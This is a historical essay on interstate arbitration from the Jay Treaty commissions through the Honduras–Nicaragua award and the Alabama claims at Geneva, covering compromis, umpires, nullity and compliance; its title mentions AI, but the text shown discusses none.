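# Interstate Arbitration from the Jay Treaty to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and What It Suggests for AI

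## What is interstate arbitration, and what makes an award binding?

Interstate arbitration is the settlement of a dispute between states by judges whom the parties choose or accept, and whose decision they agree in advance to obey. Popes and princes settled quarrels between rulers in similar ways for centuries, but the modern practice is conventionally dated from the Jay Treaty, which Britain and the United States signed in 1794. Over the next 120 years, governments sent arbitrators their disputes over borders, fishing rights, unpaid debts and the duties of neutral states in wartime. Some of these governments were great powers, which in 1914 meant Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy, along with the United States and Japan, which had joined the list around 1900. Nobody could force a great power to obey an arbitrator, so it matters a good deal what such a state had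 promised when it agreed to arbitrate.

### Who decides, and whether the result binds

Governments in dispute normally negotiate first. If that fails, they can bring in outsiders, and the methods for doing so differ in how much control the governments give up.

| Method | Who decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The disputing governments | Only if they reach an agreement |
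| Mediation | The disputing governments, on terms that a third party proposes | No; either side may refuse the terms |
| Commission of inquiry | An international panel, on the facts alone | No; the parties choose what to do about the facts |
| Arbitration | Judges whom the parties choose or accept | Yes |
| Standing court | Judges already in office when the dispute arises | Yes, if the parties have accepted the court's authority |

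At The Hague in 1907, delegates of 44 states wrote most of these distinctions into the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (Centre for International Law, 1907). Under its terms, mediation is only advice. The mediator's job ends as soon as one party rejects the proposals, and a state that accepts mediation may continue mobilizing its army in the meantime. A commission of inquiry reports on what happened and leaves the parties "entire freedom" over the consequences. Arbitration is the first method on the list in which a tribunal, rather than the parties, decides the dispute. A state that resorts to it undertakes to submit in good faith to the award, the tribunal's final decision.

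Before 1914, there was no standing court open to all states. Despite its name, the Permanent Court of Arbitration, founded in 1899, was a list of possible arbitrators with a small office.

The line between arbitration and diplomacy was less clear in practice. Many tribunals of the period were mixed commissions, whose members were mostly named by the two parties, usually with one more to break ties. The barrister V. V. Veeder (2020), in *Inter-State Arbitration*, describes the Jay Treaty's commissions as "arbitration by arbitrators in name only", because the parties' own representatives sat on them. Meshel (2019), in *225 Years to the Jay Treaty*, instead considers the mixture of law and politics a strength, especially in territorial disputes, where an arbitrator may have to be part diplomat and part judge. This history includes mixed commissions alongside other tribunals because in both,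 the governments had promised beforehand to obey the award.

### One arbitration from start to finish

Honduras and Nicaragua took a border dispute through every stage of arbitration, then disputed for years whether the award was binding. Neither state was a great power, but the process was the same as it would have been between great powers. The facts below come from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Arbitral Award Made by the King of Spain* (1960).

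Honduras and Nicaragua disputed their border from the Pacific to the Atlantic. In October 1894 they signed a treaty that assigned a mixed commission to mark it. By 1901 the commission had fixed the western part, as far as a point called the Portillo de Teotecacinte. Its members could not agree on the border east of that point, and the commission recorded their disagreement.

The next step in an arbitration is the compromis, the agreement that submits a particular dispute to arbitration and sets the questions, the judges and the rules. Here the 1894 treaty had already settled most of these points. Under the 1907 Hague rules, a compromis defines the subject of the dispute, the time for appointing arbitrators, the order and timing of the written arguments, and the deposit each side pays towards costs. It may also settle the languages, the meeting place and any special powers of the tribunal.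 The tribunal's jurisdiction, or authority to decide a given question, comes from this document, so loose drafting can give the loser an excuse to reject the award.

Then the parties choose their judges. The 1894 treaty called for one arbitrator from each country and a third from among the foreign diplomats in Guatemala. The two national arbitrators picked a Mexican chargé d'affaires in 1899 and a Mexican minister in 1902, but both men left Guatemala. In October 1904 they turned to one of the treaty's fallback choices and named the king of Spain. Monarchs were popular arbitrators. *International Arbitration*, an article in the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, says a king could leave the work to delegates, "the ultimate decision being his only in name".

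When the parties wanted a panel, the hard part was choosing the umpire, the member whose vote decides when the parties' own members split. The 1907 Convention has a default procedure for parties that cannot agree on a tribunal. Each side names two arbitrators, only one of whom may be its own national or come from its own nominees to the Hague list. The four then choose an umpire. If they tie, a third state that both parties accept makes the choice. If the parties cannot agree on such a state, each picks a different one, and those two states have two months to agree on an umpire. If they fail, each puts forward two neutral candidates, and the umpire is drawn by lot from those four. The lottery prevented a dispute over the umpire from going on forever. Some tribunals avoided the need for an umpire by having an odd number of members. The tribunal that heard the *Alabama* claims between Britain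 and the United States, for example, had five.

Each government's agent then sends the tribunal and the other side a written case, followed by a counter-case and, if necessary, a reply, with supporting documents attached. The judges normally meet only after this exchange is over, and counsel then argue aloud. The tribunal can demand papers from a party, but under the Hague rules it can only take note of a refusal. The judges deliberate in secret and decide by majority. Their award must give reasons, and an official reads it out in public.

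The king of Spain gave his award on December 23, 1906. His boundary began at the mouth of the main arm of the River Coco, on the Atlantic, and followed the deepest channel of that river and then of a tributary upstream to the Portillo. Two days later the president of Nicaragua telegraphed congratulations to the president of Honduras, whose country the award had favored.

The parties themselves have to carry out an award. In a money case, the loser pays. Mexico did so after 1875, when the British minister in Washington, acting as umpire, found that it owed the Catholic bishops of California interest on a religious fund. But Mexico withheld the interest that fell due later, and the dispute went to a second arbitration in 1902. In a boundary case, someone has to mark the line on the ground, and officials have to respect it. Nicaragua did not reach that stage; in March 1912 its foreign minister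 announced that the award on its boundary was not valid.

### Where the duty comes from

A state's duty to obey an award comes from its consent. The International Law Commission's *Model Rules on Arbitral Procedure* (1958), optional rules written by the United Nations' legal experts, begin from the principle that the undertaking to arbitrate "results from agreement between the parties" and that they must carry it out in good faith. A state has no duty to arbitrate a dispute unless it has agreed to do so.

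Consent also explains why no outside authority enforces the award. When a private arbitrator rules against a company, the winner can ask a court to seize the company's property. The winner of an interstate arbitration has no such court to go to, and the 1907 Convention contains no article on enforcement. If the parties disagree about how to carry out an award, the Convention sends them back to the tribunal that made it. The Britannica article relies on good faith and public opinion, "with the help of a world-wide press", to secure compliance, and adds that ordinary treaties rest on the same footing. The comparison with treaties is the stronger argument, because governments plainly thought treaties worth signing even though they were unenforceable too.

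Veeder observes that losing states usually comply voluntarily, and he attributes this to the moral force of a decision that the parties themselves set in motion. He may well be right, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of governments choosing which disputes to submit. They had good reason to submit the ones they could accept losing, and compliance would then be high even if awards had no moral force.

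### When a loser may call an award void

An award is final in that nobody can appeal it. At the first Hague conference, in 1899, the American delegation proposed allowing appeals for serious errors of law or fact. The Russian jurist Friedrich Martens answered that a losing government would spend the appeal period hunting for new documents while its press attacked the judges, and the conference rejected the idea. It did let the parties reserve in the compromis a right to ask for revision, but only if a decisive new fact was discovered.

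A loser can, however, claim nullity, which means that the award was never valid in the first place. The International Law Commission listed four grounds in 1958:

- the tribunal exceeded its powers;
- one of its members was corrupt;
- it gave no reasons, or seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure;
- the agreement to arbitrate was itself void.

The 1911 Britannica gives a looser but similar list: bad faith, refusal to hear one side, and excess of jurisdiction. Neither list includes mistakes about the law or the evidence, so a state that agrees to arbitrate accepts the risk of a bad decision.

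A state can challenge an award on the ground that the arbitrator exceeded his powers, but it can be hard to judge whether he did. In 1831 the king of the Netherlands, as sole arbitrator between Britain and the United States, was asked to fix the north-eastern boundary of Maine. According to the Britannica article, the maps were too poor for the king's representatives to work from, so he ordered a further survey, which the terms of the reference did not allow, and the United States repudiated the award. The Americans also objected that on the main stretch of the line he had recommended a compromise instead of deciding which claim was right. The two governments settled the boundary by negotiation in 1842.

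A tribunal needs some authority to interpret its own compromis, or either party could stop a case by disputing what the document means. Yet if its interpretation were always conclusive, no tribunal could ever exceed its powers. Members of the International Law Commission (1958) disagreed about this problem. Alfred Verdross held that a tribunal has obviously exceeded its powers if it decides by its own sense of fairness when the compromis forbids it to. J. P. A. François and Gerald Fitzmaurice worried that losing states would abuse this objection. Both points seem correct, but before 1914 no court had general authority to say which one applied, so the loser in effect judged its own complaint. Even today, Veeder notes, the International Court of Justice can review an award between states only if both consent in some form.

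Honduras and Nicaragua did consent, in 1957, and the International Court of Justice considered Nicaragua's objections to the award. Nicaragua argued that the 1894 treaty, which was to last ten years, had expired ten days before the king accepted his appointment. The judges counted the ten years from the exchange of ratifications in December 1896. They doubted that the two governments would have picked an arbitrator with only five days left on the treaty, as Nicaragua's dating implied. Nicaragua also said that the king had ignored the treaty's rules, made essential errors and given inadequate reasons. The Court found that he had not exceeded his authority and had given adequate reasons, and it held that weighing the evidence was the arbitrator's job. In any case, Nicaragua could no longer challenge the award, because it had taken full part in the proceedings and treated the award as binding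 for years. In 1960, almost 54 years after the award, the Court held by fourteen votes to one that Nicaragua had to carry it out.

### Promises about future disputes

A government that agrees to arbitrate an existing dispute makes a fairly limited commitment, because it knows the facts, can estimate its chances and can see what it stands to lose. Under a general arbitration treaty, states make a larger commitment, which is to arbitrate future disputes of stated kinds. Diplomats called this duty compulsory or obligatory arbitration. Those terms can mislead, because states still consented to the duty, but did so earlier and with less information.

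Most governments that signed such treaties wanted to be able to refuse arbitration in some cases. The vital-interests exception excuses a state from arbitrating disputes that touch its vital interests, independence or honour. Veeder cites a 1911 treaty between France and Denmark that covered legal disputes subject to this exception, but withdrew the exception for money claims, commercial treaties, copyright, posts and telegraphs. The two governments were willing to accept binding arbitration without the exception on the matters least likely to cause a war.

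Much depended on who decided whether the exception applied. Under the 1907 Convention, one party to a general treaty could in some circumstances ask the Permanent Court of Arbitration to draw up a compromis that the other would not sign. The other party could block the request by declaring that it considered the dispute outside the compulsory class, unless the treaty left that question to the tribunal. The 1958 model rules would give states fewer ways to avoid arbitration. They would send the question of whether a dispute was covered to the International Court of Justice and let that court's president appoint any missing arbitrators after three months.

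Lawyers tried to draw the boundary in a more principled way by asking whether a dispute was justiciable, meaning that judges could decide it by applying rules of law. A disagreement over what a fishing treaty means is justiciable, but one over who should dominate a region is not, because there is no legal rule for deciding it.

### How many arbitrations there were

The Britannica article counts 172 international arbitrations between 1820 and 1900.

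| Period | Arbitrations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1840 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 1840–1860 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 1860–1880 | 44 | 2.2 |
| 1880–1900 | 90 | 4.5 |

Britain was a party to arbitration most often, followed by the United States. The next most frequent European parties were France, Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands. Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary were not among the most frequent parties.

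The upward trend is clear, but the totals depend heavily on definitions. Harris (2015), in *Between Law and Diplomacy*, finds more than 1,000 arbitration agreements from the late eighteenth century through the First World War. His figure covers a longer period and includes agreements to arbitrate future disputes, many of which never produced a case. Mixed commissions are also hard to count. The Jay Treaty's commissions issued more than 500 decisions by Veeder's count, and a compiler may record these as one arbitration, several or hundreds.

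Sources differ on where modern interstate arbitration begins. *Survey of international arbitrations, 1794-1989* (Stuyt, 1990) starts with the year of the Jay Treaty, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *History* begins its account of successful arbitrations with the same treaty. The legal historian Alan Nissel instead considers a commission that the United States and Mexico set up in 1868 the modern prototype.

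These lists also give every case the same weight. The Britannica's tables include a dispute between Britain and Germany over guano islets off south-west Africa, and one between Bulgaria and Serbia over land near a single village. Neither is comparable in importance to the *Alabama* claims, which arose from Britain's conduct during the American Civil War. And because the lists include only arbitrations, they leave out every dispute that a government refused to arbitrate.

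## How did the Jay Treaty commissions work, and why did two of them stall?

Britain and the United States set up three commissions under the Jay Treaty of 1794, to deal with a boundary river, unpaid debts and captured ships. The river commission finished in 1798. The other two stopped in 1799, after the American members walked out of the debts commission and Britain pulled its members out of the ships commission in reprisal. The ships commission resumed only after the two governments negotiated a settlement of the debts.

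### The quarrels behind the treaty

By 1794 Britain and the United States had both broken the 1783 treaty that ended the American Revolution. British troops still held seven forts on American territory, which helped Britain control a fur trade worth £200,000 to £250,000 a year (Hickey, 2025, *The Jay Treaty of 1794*). Britain had also refused to pay for the runaway slaves its forces took with them when they left. Southern states, meanwhile, had passed laws that kept British merchants from collecting prewar debts. Each government said the other had broken the treaty first.

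Britain's war with France, which began in 1793, made matters worse. British warships and privateers seized about 250 American merchant ships that were trading with the French West Indies, and by March 1794 British courts in the Caribbean had condemned 150 of them. Meanwhile the governor-general of Canada told a group of Indians that he expected war with the United States within the year.

Neither government wanted that war. The United States was too weak to take the forts or stop the Royal Navy. Close to 90 percent of federal revenue came from duties on imports and shipping, and about 90 percent of imports came from Britain and its territories. Britain was fighting a large war in Europe and did not want to alienate its main trading partner. *Present-Day Relevance of the Jay Treaty Arbitrations* (Schwarzenberger, 1978) adds that Britain hoped to detach the United States from revolutionary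 France. President Washington sent John Jay, the chief justice, to London, where he and the foreign secretary, Lord Grenville, signed a treaty on November 19, 1794.

Only some of the quarrels went to commissioners. Britain agreed to leave the forts, and did so. Jay gave up the claim for the slaves and won no concession on the navy's practice of forcing sailors off American ships into its own service. The commissions got three disputes that depended on evidence about past events. In Schwarzenberger's account, referring them to commissioners also allowed the two governments to leave awkward questions to the law while American opinion was hostile to the treaty.

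### Filling the seats, and counting the votes

The Jay Treaty let each government appoint one member of the river commission and two members of each of the others. Those members then had to agree on one more. If they failed, each side proposed a name and the commissioners drew one of the two by lot.

Grenville had suggested letting the commissioners call in people from an "Indifferent Nation", meaning a neutral one. The final text did not require this, and on the debts and ships commissions each side proposed its own countrymen, so the draw decided which country would have a majority. Britain won the draw for the debts commission and the United States won it for the ships commission.

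| Commission | Members | Last member chosen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Croix River (Article V) | 3 | Egbert Benson, American, by agreement | Joint declaration in 1798 |
| Debts to British creditors (Article VI) | 5 | John Guillemard, British, by lot | Stopped in 1799; lump sum agreed in 1802 |
| Captured ships (Article VII) | 5 | John Trumbull, American, by lot | Suspended in 1799; finished in 1804 |

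Decisions on debts and ships required only a majority, although some later accounts say they had to be unanimous. Under Article VI, three commissioners were a quorum if they included the fifth member and at least one member from each side, and a majority of those present decided. Article VII adopted the same procedure. The mistake may come from Article VI's requirement that the choice of the fifth member be unanimous.

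Article V has no voting rule. It required the commissioners to sign and seal a declaration, so the US attorney general concluded that all three had to agree. The secretary of state overruled him, and Grenville also thought a majority was enough. The commissioners never had to settle the question, because all three signed.

The rule about who had to be present was the weak point. It stopped one side from deciding cases alone, but it also let two commissioners halt the work by staying away.

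### The river

The 1783 treaty made the St Croix River part of the boundary between the United States and British North America, but the two governments disagreed about which river that was. The British commissioner, Thomas Barclay of Nova Scotia, had fought on the British side in the Revolution and had been a student of Jay's. The American commissioner, David Howell, was a former attorney general of Rhode Island. They agreed on Benson as the third commissioner. He was an American who was related to Barclay and had grown up in his family, and Barclay hoped Benson would be "cool, sensible and dispassionate".

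The *Declaration of the Commissioners under Article 5 of the Jay Treaty*, signed by Barclay, Howell and Benson in October 1798, identified a river that enters Passamaquoddy Bay and followed its northern branch where it forks. It placed the source at a stake near a yellow birch tree hooped with iron. Schwarzenberger considers the result a sensible accommodation, given the thin evidence and largely unexplored country, and thinks getting all three signatures took some compromise. The finding lasted, and when the two governments settled the rest of the Maine boundary in 1842, they began their line at the monument at this source.

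### The debts, and the American walkout

The debts commission met in Philadelphia and had much more money at stake. In 1791 British merchants had put their claims at nearly £5 million, plus up to £2 million in interest, or about $31 million altogether. Officials on both sides thought these figures inflated.

Article VI made the United States liable for losses that creditors suffered because of legal obstacles after the peace, but only if the creditors could not get full compensation in the ordinary courts. It excluded losses caused by a debtor's insolvency or a creditor's own delay. So before the commissioners could value a claim, they had to decide whether the treaty covered it.

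The three British members wanted to settle disputes over the commission's jurisdiction by majority vote. The two Americans answered that they could withdraw if they thought a claim lay outside that jurisdiction. The American secretary of state also distrusted the umpire, John Guillemard. He complained that Thomas Macdonald, one of the British members, in effect controlled three votes, and that Guillemard had joined the British members' private deliberations. The Americans left in 1799, and the commission could not act without them.

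The Americans' position had some logic, since the United States had agreed to pay only certain kinds of claims, but it would have let either side halt the commission at will.

### The ships, and the case of the *Betsey*

The same dispute arose in London with the sides reversed. The ships commission had three American members, the lawyers Christopher Gore and William Pinkney and the painter Trumbull, who had been Jay's secretary during the treaty negotiations. When John Nicholl, an admiralty law specialist and one of the two British members, took a government post, Britain replaced him, and the United States did not object.

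This commission could award compensation only if a shipowner could not get it through ordinary judicial proceedings, so it had to decide what to do about claims still pending in the British prize courts, which ruled on whether a captured ship was lawful prize. The question came up over two ships, the *Betsey* and the *Sally*. The British members denied that the commission could determine its own jurisdiction. Gore and Pinkney wrote opinions asserting that it could, and these became leading authorities. Gore also insisted that he was "constituted a Judge for both" countries, not an advocate for his own.

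Grenville and the lord chancellor had little patience with the British members' doubts. Grenville told them to decide every question "according to the conviction of their consciences", and they stopped resisting. He may have seen that if the British members could block the commission in London, the Americans could do the same in Philadelphia, though this is a guess.

The two disputes make it hard to believe that the commissioners were simply following the law. In Philadelphia the British argued for majority rule on jurisdiction and the Americans argued against it, while in London each side took the opposite view. Different men sat on the two commissions, so no individual had changed his mind, but both commissions divided by nationality, and each group took the position that suited its country. Schwarzenberger finds this disturbing because the conditions were so favorable. The two countries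 shared legal traditions, and both regarded the commissioners as men of integrity.

### The reprisal and the settlement of 1802

The British government treated the American walkout in Philadelphia as a breach of the treaty and withdrew its own members from the London commission, where more than 400 claims were pending. With American shipowners and British creditors both waiting for their money, each government had a reason to settle.

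The two governments negotiated a lump sum instead of trying to revive the debts commission. The American government had first tried to agree with Britain on what Article VI meant, but ran into great difficulties, according to a presidential message to Congress of April 1802, reprinted in HistoryCentral's *British Debt*. In the *Convention Regarding Articles 6 and 7 of the Jay Treaty*, signed on January 8, 1802, the United States promised £600,000 in three annual instalments. At the agreed rate of $4.44 to the pound, that came to $2,664,000, less than a tenth of what the merchants had claimed in 1791. Under the convention, the ships commissioners also went back to work, and they finished in 1804.

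Published figures for Britain's payment on the ship claims differ. Schwarzenberger, relying on the American jurist John Bassett Moore, gives $11,650,000, while Hickey gives $10,345,000. Both come to £2,330,000, the first at $5 to the pound and the second at $4.44, so they are almost certainly the same payment. Hickey's figure is better for comparison with the American payment, which is also converted at $4.44.

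Hickey calculates that the United States gained a net $4,874,000, but he seems to have subtracted the debt settlement twice. His figure for American payments to British merchants, $2,807,000, already appears to include the $2,664,000 for debts. The remaining $143,000 or so was probably for British ships and cargoes, since Article VII also covered captures in American waters and by vessels armed in American ports. Counting the debt settlement once gives a net gain of about $7.5 million. Britain, much the stronger power, paid nearly four times as much as it received.

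### Did modern arbitration begin here?

Later lawyers credited the Jay Treaty commissions with establishing that international tribunals may decide by majority, rule on their own jurisdiction and apply international law. Schwarzenberger shows that this reputation came late. Henry Wheaton's 1845 history of international law mentioned the treaty only briefly, and several standard works of the following decades ignored either the treaty or its commissions. That changed in 1898, when Moore published the records in a six-volume history of American arbitrations. The commissions were an obvious starting point for him because they were the first international arbitrations in which the United States took part. In 1905 the French writers Lapradelle and Politis described them as the start of a new era. By then a growing movement wanted to reform international relations, and the 1794 treaty gave it a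 respectable precedent.

People had not entirely forgotten the commissions before then. The Gazette, Britain's official newspaper, printed an argument about interest payments, apparently from the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the writer cited Nicholl's practice on the ships commission as a precedent. Commissions of this kind also predated the Jay Treaty of 1794. A 1654 peace treaty between England and the Netherlands sent disputes to commissioners from both sides and, if they could not agree, to commissioners named by the Protestant Swiss cantons.

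The case for the commissions' legal importance is weaker than the tradition suggests. The treaty itself allowed the debts and ships commissions to decide by majority vote, so their practice does not show that tribunals could do so without a treaty provision. Only the ships commission made much use of international law. On both commissions, the majority claimed the power to decide the commission's own jurisdiction, and the minority denied it. The governments let the ships commission go ahead but settled the debts themselves, so the commissions supplied the argument for this power without making it generally accepted. The question came up again at Geneva in 1872, and the Hague conventions of 1899 and 1907 wrote the power into their rules.

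It still makes sense to start a history of Anglo-American arbitration in 1794, because the two governments kept using similar commissions even after another war.

### From Ghent to the claims commission of 1853

The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, sent several boundary questions to new commissions with one member from each country and no umpire. Under the text printed in The Gazette, the commission could reach a decision on the islands near the mouth of the St Croix only if its two members agreed. This removed the lottery, but it also meant the commission could not break a tie itself.

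The Treaty of Ghent's process worked for some questions. The United Nations' *Reports of International Arbitral Awards* lists decisions on the disputed islands in 1817 and on the boundary through the St Lawrence and the lower Great Lakes in 1822. Also in 1822, the tsar of Russia ruled for the United States in a dispute over the treaty's first article, about enslaved people whom British forces had carried away.

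The commissioners for the land boundary north of the St Croix could not agree, which left more than 12,000 square miles in dispute. The 1783 treaty ran the line due north from the river's source to "highlands" that divided the rivers flowing into the St Lawrence from those flowing into the Atlantic. Britain and the United States put these highlands in very different places. The Treaty of Ghent provided for a friendly sovereign to decide such a deadlock. In 1827 the two governments agreed to refer the dispute to one, and they chose the king of the Netherlands.

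In his award of January 10, 1831, the king found that neither claim fitted the treaty well enough and proposed a compromise line between the two, mostly along rivers. William Preble, the American minister at The Hague, protested within two days. The printed *Decision of the arbiter* includes both the award and his protest. The US Senate rejected the award in 1832. The American objection to a compromise was legally reasonable, but the award was a good practical proposal. The governments spent eleven more years in dispute before negotiating a line in 1842 that followed the king's fairly closely.

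Britain and the United States agreed to the next general claims commission in 1853, to deal with private citizens' claims that had arisen since the Treaty of Ghent. Each government named one commissioner, and this time there was an umpire, Joshua Bates, an American-born banker who worked in London. In December 1854 he ruled against Britain over the *Washington*, an American fishing schooner seized in the Bay of Fundy, and the *Enterprise*, an American brig carrying enslaved people whom the authorities in Bermuda had freed.

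## Why did Britain accept a tribunal's judgment over the Alabama?

By the 1850s Britain and the United States were used to sending the claims of merchants and shipowners to commissioners. The *Alabama* claims were more serious, because the United States was accusing the British government itself of misconduct. During the American Civil War, British yards built ships that the Confederacy used to raid the Union's merchant fleet, and the United States wanted Britain to pay for the damage. Britain refused in 1865 to let anyone else judge the matter, but in 1871 it agreed by treaty to a tribunal. It lost in 1872 and paid $15.5 million in 1873. By 1871 British ministers were worried that American shipyards might build raiders for Britain's enemies in its next war, and the treaty let them accept a judgment without first admitting fault.

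### A warship from a private yard

The Confederacy had few shipyards and almost no navy, so in 1861 it sent agents to buy ships in Britain, which declared itself neutral that May. Britain's Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 prohibited fitting out or arming a ship in Britain for a foreign war, but an English court later held that it did not prohibit building one. A yard could launch an unarmed hull, and the buyer could arm it abroad. *Swords into Plowshares* (Park, 2021) describes how the Laird yard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, did this with hull number 290, which was supposedly for the Italian government.

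Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, asked the British government to detain the ship. Lord Russell, the foreign secretary, replied that he could not act without evidence. The American consul at Liverpool then collected copies of Confederate agents' letters and sworn statements from sailors who had signed on, and Adams forwarded them in July 1862. The government's lawyers lost several days because the most senior of them, Sir John Harding, had suffered a mental breakdown while the papers were at his house. They advised detention on July 29, but that same day the ship left the Mersey for what looked like a trial run, with music and guests on board, and did not return.

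The ship sailed to Terceira in the Azores, where two other ships from Britain delivered its guns and supplies. Raphael Semmes took command there, and the ship became the CSS *Alabama*, with a mostly British crew of more than a hundred. Over the next two years it raided shipping from the Atlantic to the South China Sea, until a Union warship sank it off Cherbourg in June 1864. Park puts its captures at 60 merchant ships and whalers, and the Library of Congress counts 58.

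Two other raiders mattered at the arbitration. The *Florida* left Liverpool in early 1862 as the *Oreto* and went to Nassau, in the British Bahamas. A Royal Navy officer inspected it there and reported that it had no room for cargo, but a local judge released it. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant ship and took on guns near Madeira. In early 1865 it put in at Melbourne, where it recruited more men, though its captain gave the port authorities his word as a gentleman that he had recruited nobody. The ship went on capturing American whalers in the North Pacific for months after the main Confederate army had surrendered.

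By 1863 the British government had become stricter. *Alabama Claims*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the authorities halted another suspected raider, the *Alexandra*, in April and detained two armored rams in September. These actions weakened Britain's later argument that it had lacked the legal power to stop the *Alabama*. The *Alexandra*'s owners won their case in court, which gave the argument some basis, but the government kept the rams anyway and bought them for the Royal Navy.

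### The refusal of 1865 and the rejected convention

The United States first suggested arbitration in 1863, and Russell answered in full in a note of August 30, 1865. He said arbitrators would have to decide whether the British government had acted in good faith, or whether its lawyers had correctly understood a British statute. He thought no foreign government could judge either question without insulting the Crown. Her Majesty's government, he wrote, were "the sole guardians of their own honour". Russell was in effect claiming the vital-interests exception before any treaty included it.

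Russell did offer a commission for whatever wartime claims the two governments agreed to refer to it. People in London doubted what he meant, as Adams reported in *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*, and he had to send a second note. It became clear that he would not refer the claims over the *Alabama* and *Shenandoah*. He held that a government was not responsible for what its subjects did beyond its jurisdiction and control.

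Russell's successors gave up this position within a few years. In January 1869 the two governments signed the Johnson–Clarendon Convention, which would have sent all private claims since 1853, including those over the raiders, to a mixed commission. The Senate rejected it in April by 54 votes to 1. The convention contained no word of regret, and it treated the destruction of American shipping as one more set of private losses. Charles Sumner, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, argued that those losses were the smaller part of the injury. He held that British help had doubled the length of the war, making Britain responsible for about $2 billion. According to Park, Sumner at first wanted Britain to hand over Canada and leave the Western Hemisphere.

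Britain had therefore accepted arbitration in principle two years before the treaty that produced the Geneva tribunal. British lawyers later used this to argue, in a text printed in The Gazette, that even if Britain owed interest on the claims, the United States was responsible for the delay caused by the Senate's vote.

### What had changed by 1871

*Washington, Treaty of*, another encyclopedia article, attributes the end of British reluctance to the Franco-Prussian War, Russia's denunciation of the Black Sea agreement and pressure from financial interests. Britain had already agreed to arbitrate in the convention of 1869, so these events explain why it offered better terms more than why it accepted arbitration.

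Prussia's defeat of France in 1870 left Britain without its ally from the Crimean War. That autumn Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits the two allies had imposed on its Black Sea fleet after that war. British ministers had to consider fighting Russia again, and they had by far the largest merchant fleet in the world to protect. If a neutral could build raiders for one side and escape responsibility, American yards could build them for Russia. In 1866 the US House of Representatives had passed a bill to let Americans sell warships to countries at war, although it never became law.

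Park similarly argues that Britain would have wanted honest American neutrality in a war with the new German empire. Germany had only a small navy in 1871, so Russia was probably the more immediate concern. Parliament had also closed the gap in British law in August 1870, when it passed a new Foreign Enlistment Act that made it an offense to build a ship for a foreign power at war with a friendly one.

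Britain was also vulnerable in Canada, where the border with the United States was long and mostly unfortified, and it was withdrawing its garrisons. Bankers also wanted a settlement, because the American government was trying to refinance its war debt and needed buyers in London. On the American side, Sumner lost his committee chairmanship in March 1871, during the negotiations.

### The bargain in the Treaty of Washington

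Five commissioners from each side negotiated in Washington and signed a treaty on May 8, 1871. The British commissioners included Sir John Macdonald, the prime minister of Canada. The text, printed in American law as *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain*, begins with the expression of regret that the Senate had found lacking in 1869. Britain regretted the escape, "under whatever circumstances", of the *Alabama* and other vessels, and the damage they did. The same article states that Britain did not admit the claims.

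The two governments then agreed on the law that the arbitrators would apply. Under three rules, a neutral government had to:

- use "due diligence" to prevent anyone from fitting out, arming or equipping a ship in its territory if it had reasonable ground to believe that the ship would fight a friendly power, and to stop such a ship from leaving if anyone had adapted it there for war;
- keep both sides in a war from using its ports as a naval base, or for renewing military supplies or recruiting men;
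- use due diligence in its own waters, and over everyone within its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of these duties.

Britain declared that these rules had not been law when the ships escaped, but agreed that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to follow them. This was a large concession, because it made Britain answerable for conduct in 1862 under a standard written in 1871 and conceded much of its defense over the *Alabama*. In return, both countries promised to follow the rules towards each other in future, which was valuable to Britain because it had far more merchant ships to lose. The two governments also agreed to invite other maritime powers to accept the rules, but they disagreed about what the rules meant and never sent a joint invitation.

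The tribunal had five members. Britain and the United States each named one, and the heads of state of Italy, Switzerland and Brazil named the others. If any of those three did not name someone within two months, the king of Sweden and Norway would choose instead. Neither country could win a majority by lot or halt the work by staying away, as had been possible on the Jay Treaty's commissions. Outsiders held three of the five seats, a majority of the whole tribunal decided every question, and the treaty did not require a member from each side to be present.

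The two national members were hardly impartial. The United States appointed Adams, who had written the warnings that Britain ignored. Britain appointed Sir Alexander Cockburn, the lord chief justice, who, according to Park, had advised the prime minister that the *Alabama* could leave Birkenhead. The other three were Count Federico Sclopis, an Italian jurist, who presided; Jakob Stämpfli, a former Swiss president; and the Baron d'Itajubá, Brazil's minister in Paris.

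### The quarrel over indirect claims

The tribunal met at Geneva on December 15, 1871, and each government submitted its printed case. The American case, reproduced by the U.S. State Department, described British territory as the Confederates' naval base and arsenal throughout the war. Besides the value of lost ships and cargoes, the United States demanded compensation for higher insurance premiums, for the transfer of American shipping to foreign flags, and for the cost of prolonging the war after the Battle of Gettysburg in July 1863. Park puts these indirect claims at $2 billion, which seems to be Sumner's old figure.

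The treaty did not settle whether the tribunal could hear claims for indirect losses. It referred to the arbitrators all claims "growing out of acts committed by" the ships, which might include claims for prolonging the war. During the negotiations, the American commissioners had declined to estimate their indirect losses, in the hope of an amicable settlement. The British understood the treaty to be that settlement, so they believed the Americans had dropped the claims. The Americans thought an amicable settlement had meant a lump sum agreed on the spot, which Britain had not offered.

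On February 3, 1872, Lord Granville, now foreign secretary, told the American minister in London that Britain did not accept the tribunal's authority over the indirect claims. In the same note, printed in The Gazette, he hoped the arbitration would still show the world "how two great nations can settle matters in dispute". Britain filed its counter-case in April but reserved its position. The two governments then tried to add a treaty article barring each from making such claims against the other in future. The Senate changed the wording in May, Britain rejected the change, and the governments still had no agreement when the date for final arguments arrived.

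On June 15 the American agent delivered his argument. The British agent, Lord Tenterden, withheld his and asked for an eight-month adjournment. Britain feared that filing the argument would look like accepting the tribunal's power to decide the disputed claims.

Neither government could easily give way. British ministers had told Parliament that the claims were outside the treaty. President Grant faced an election in November and could not be seen to withdraw them on British orders. But Hamilton Fish, his secretary of state, had never expected to win the claims and did not much want to. The United States was usually neutral in other countries' wars, and a precedent that made neutrals liable for such claims could one day cost it a fortune. Fish wanted the arbitrators to reject the claims so that the government would not have to abandon them.

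After private talks between the two sides' agents and lawyers, Adams led the search for a solution. On June 19 Sclopis read a declaration from the arbitrators. They stated that, under international law, the indirect claims could not support an award of damages between nations, and that they would exclude them even if the two governments had agreed on the tribunal's authority. They gave no opinion on whether the treaty allowed them to decide those claims. On June 25 the American agent announced that his government accepted the declaration and would no longer press the claims. Two days later Tenterden withdrew his request for an adjournment and filed the British argument.

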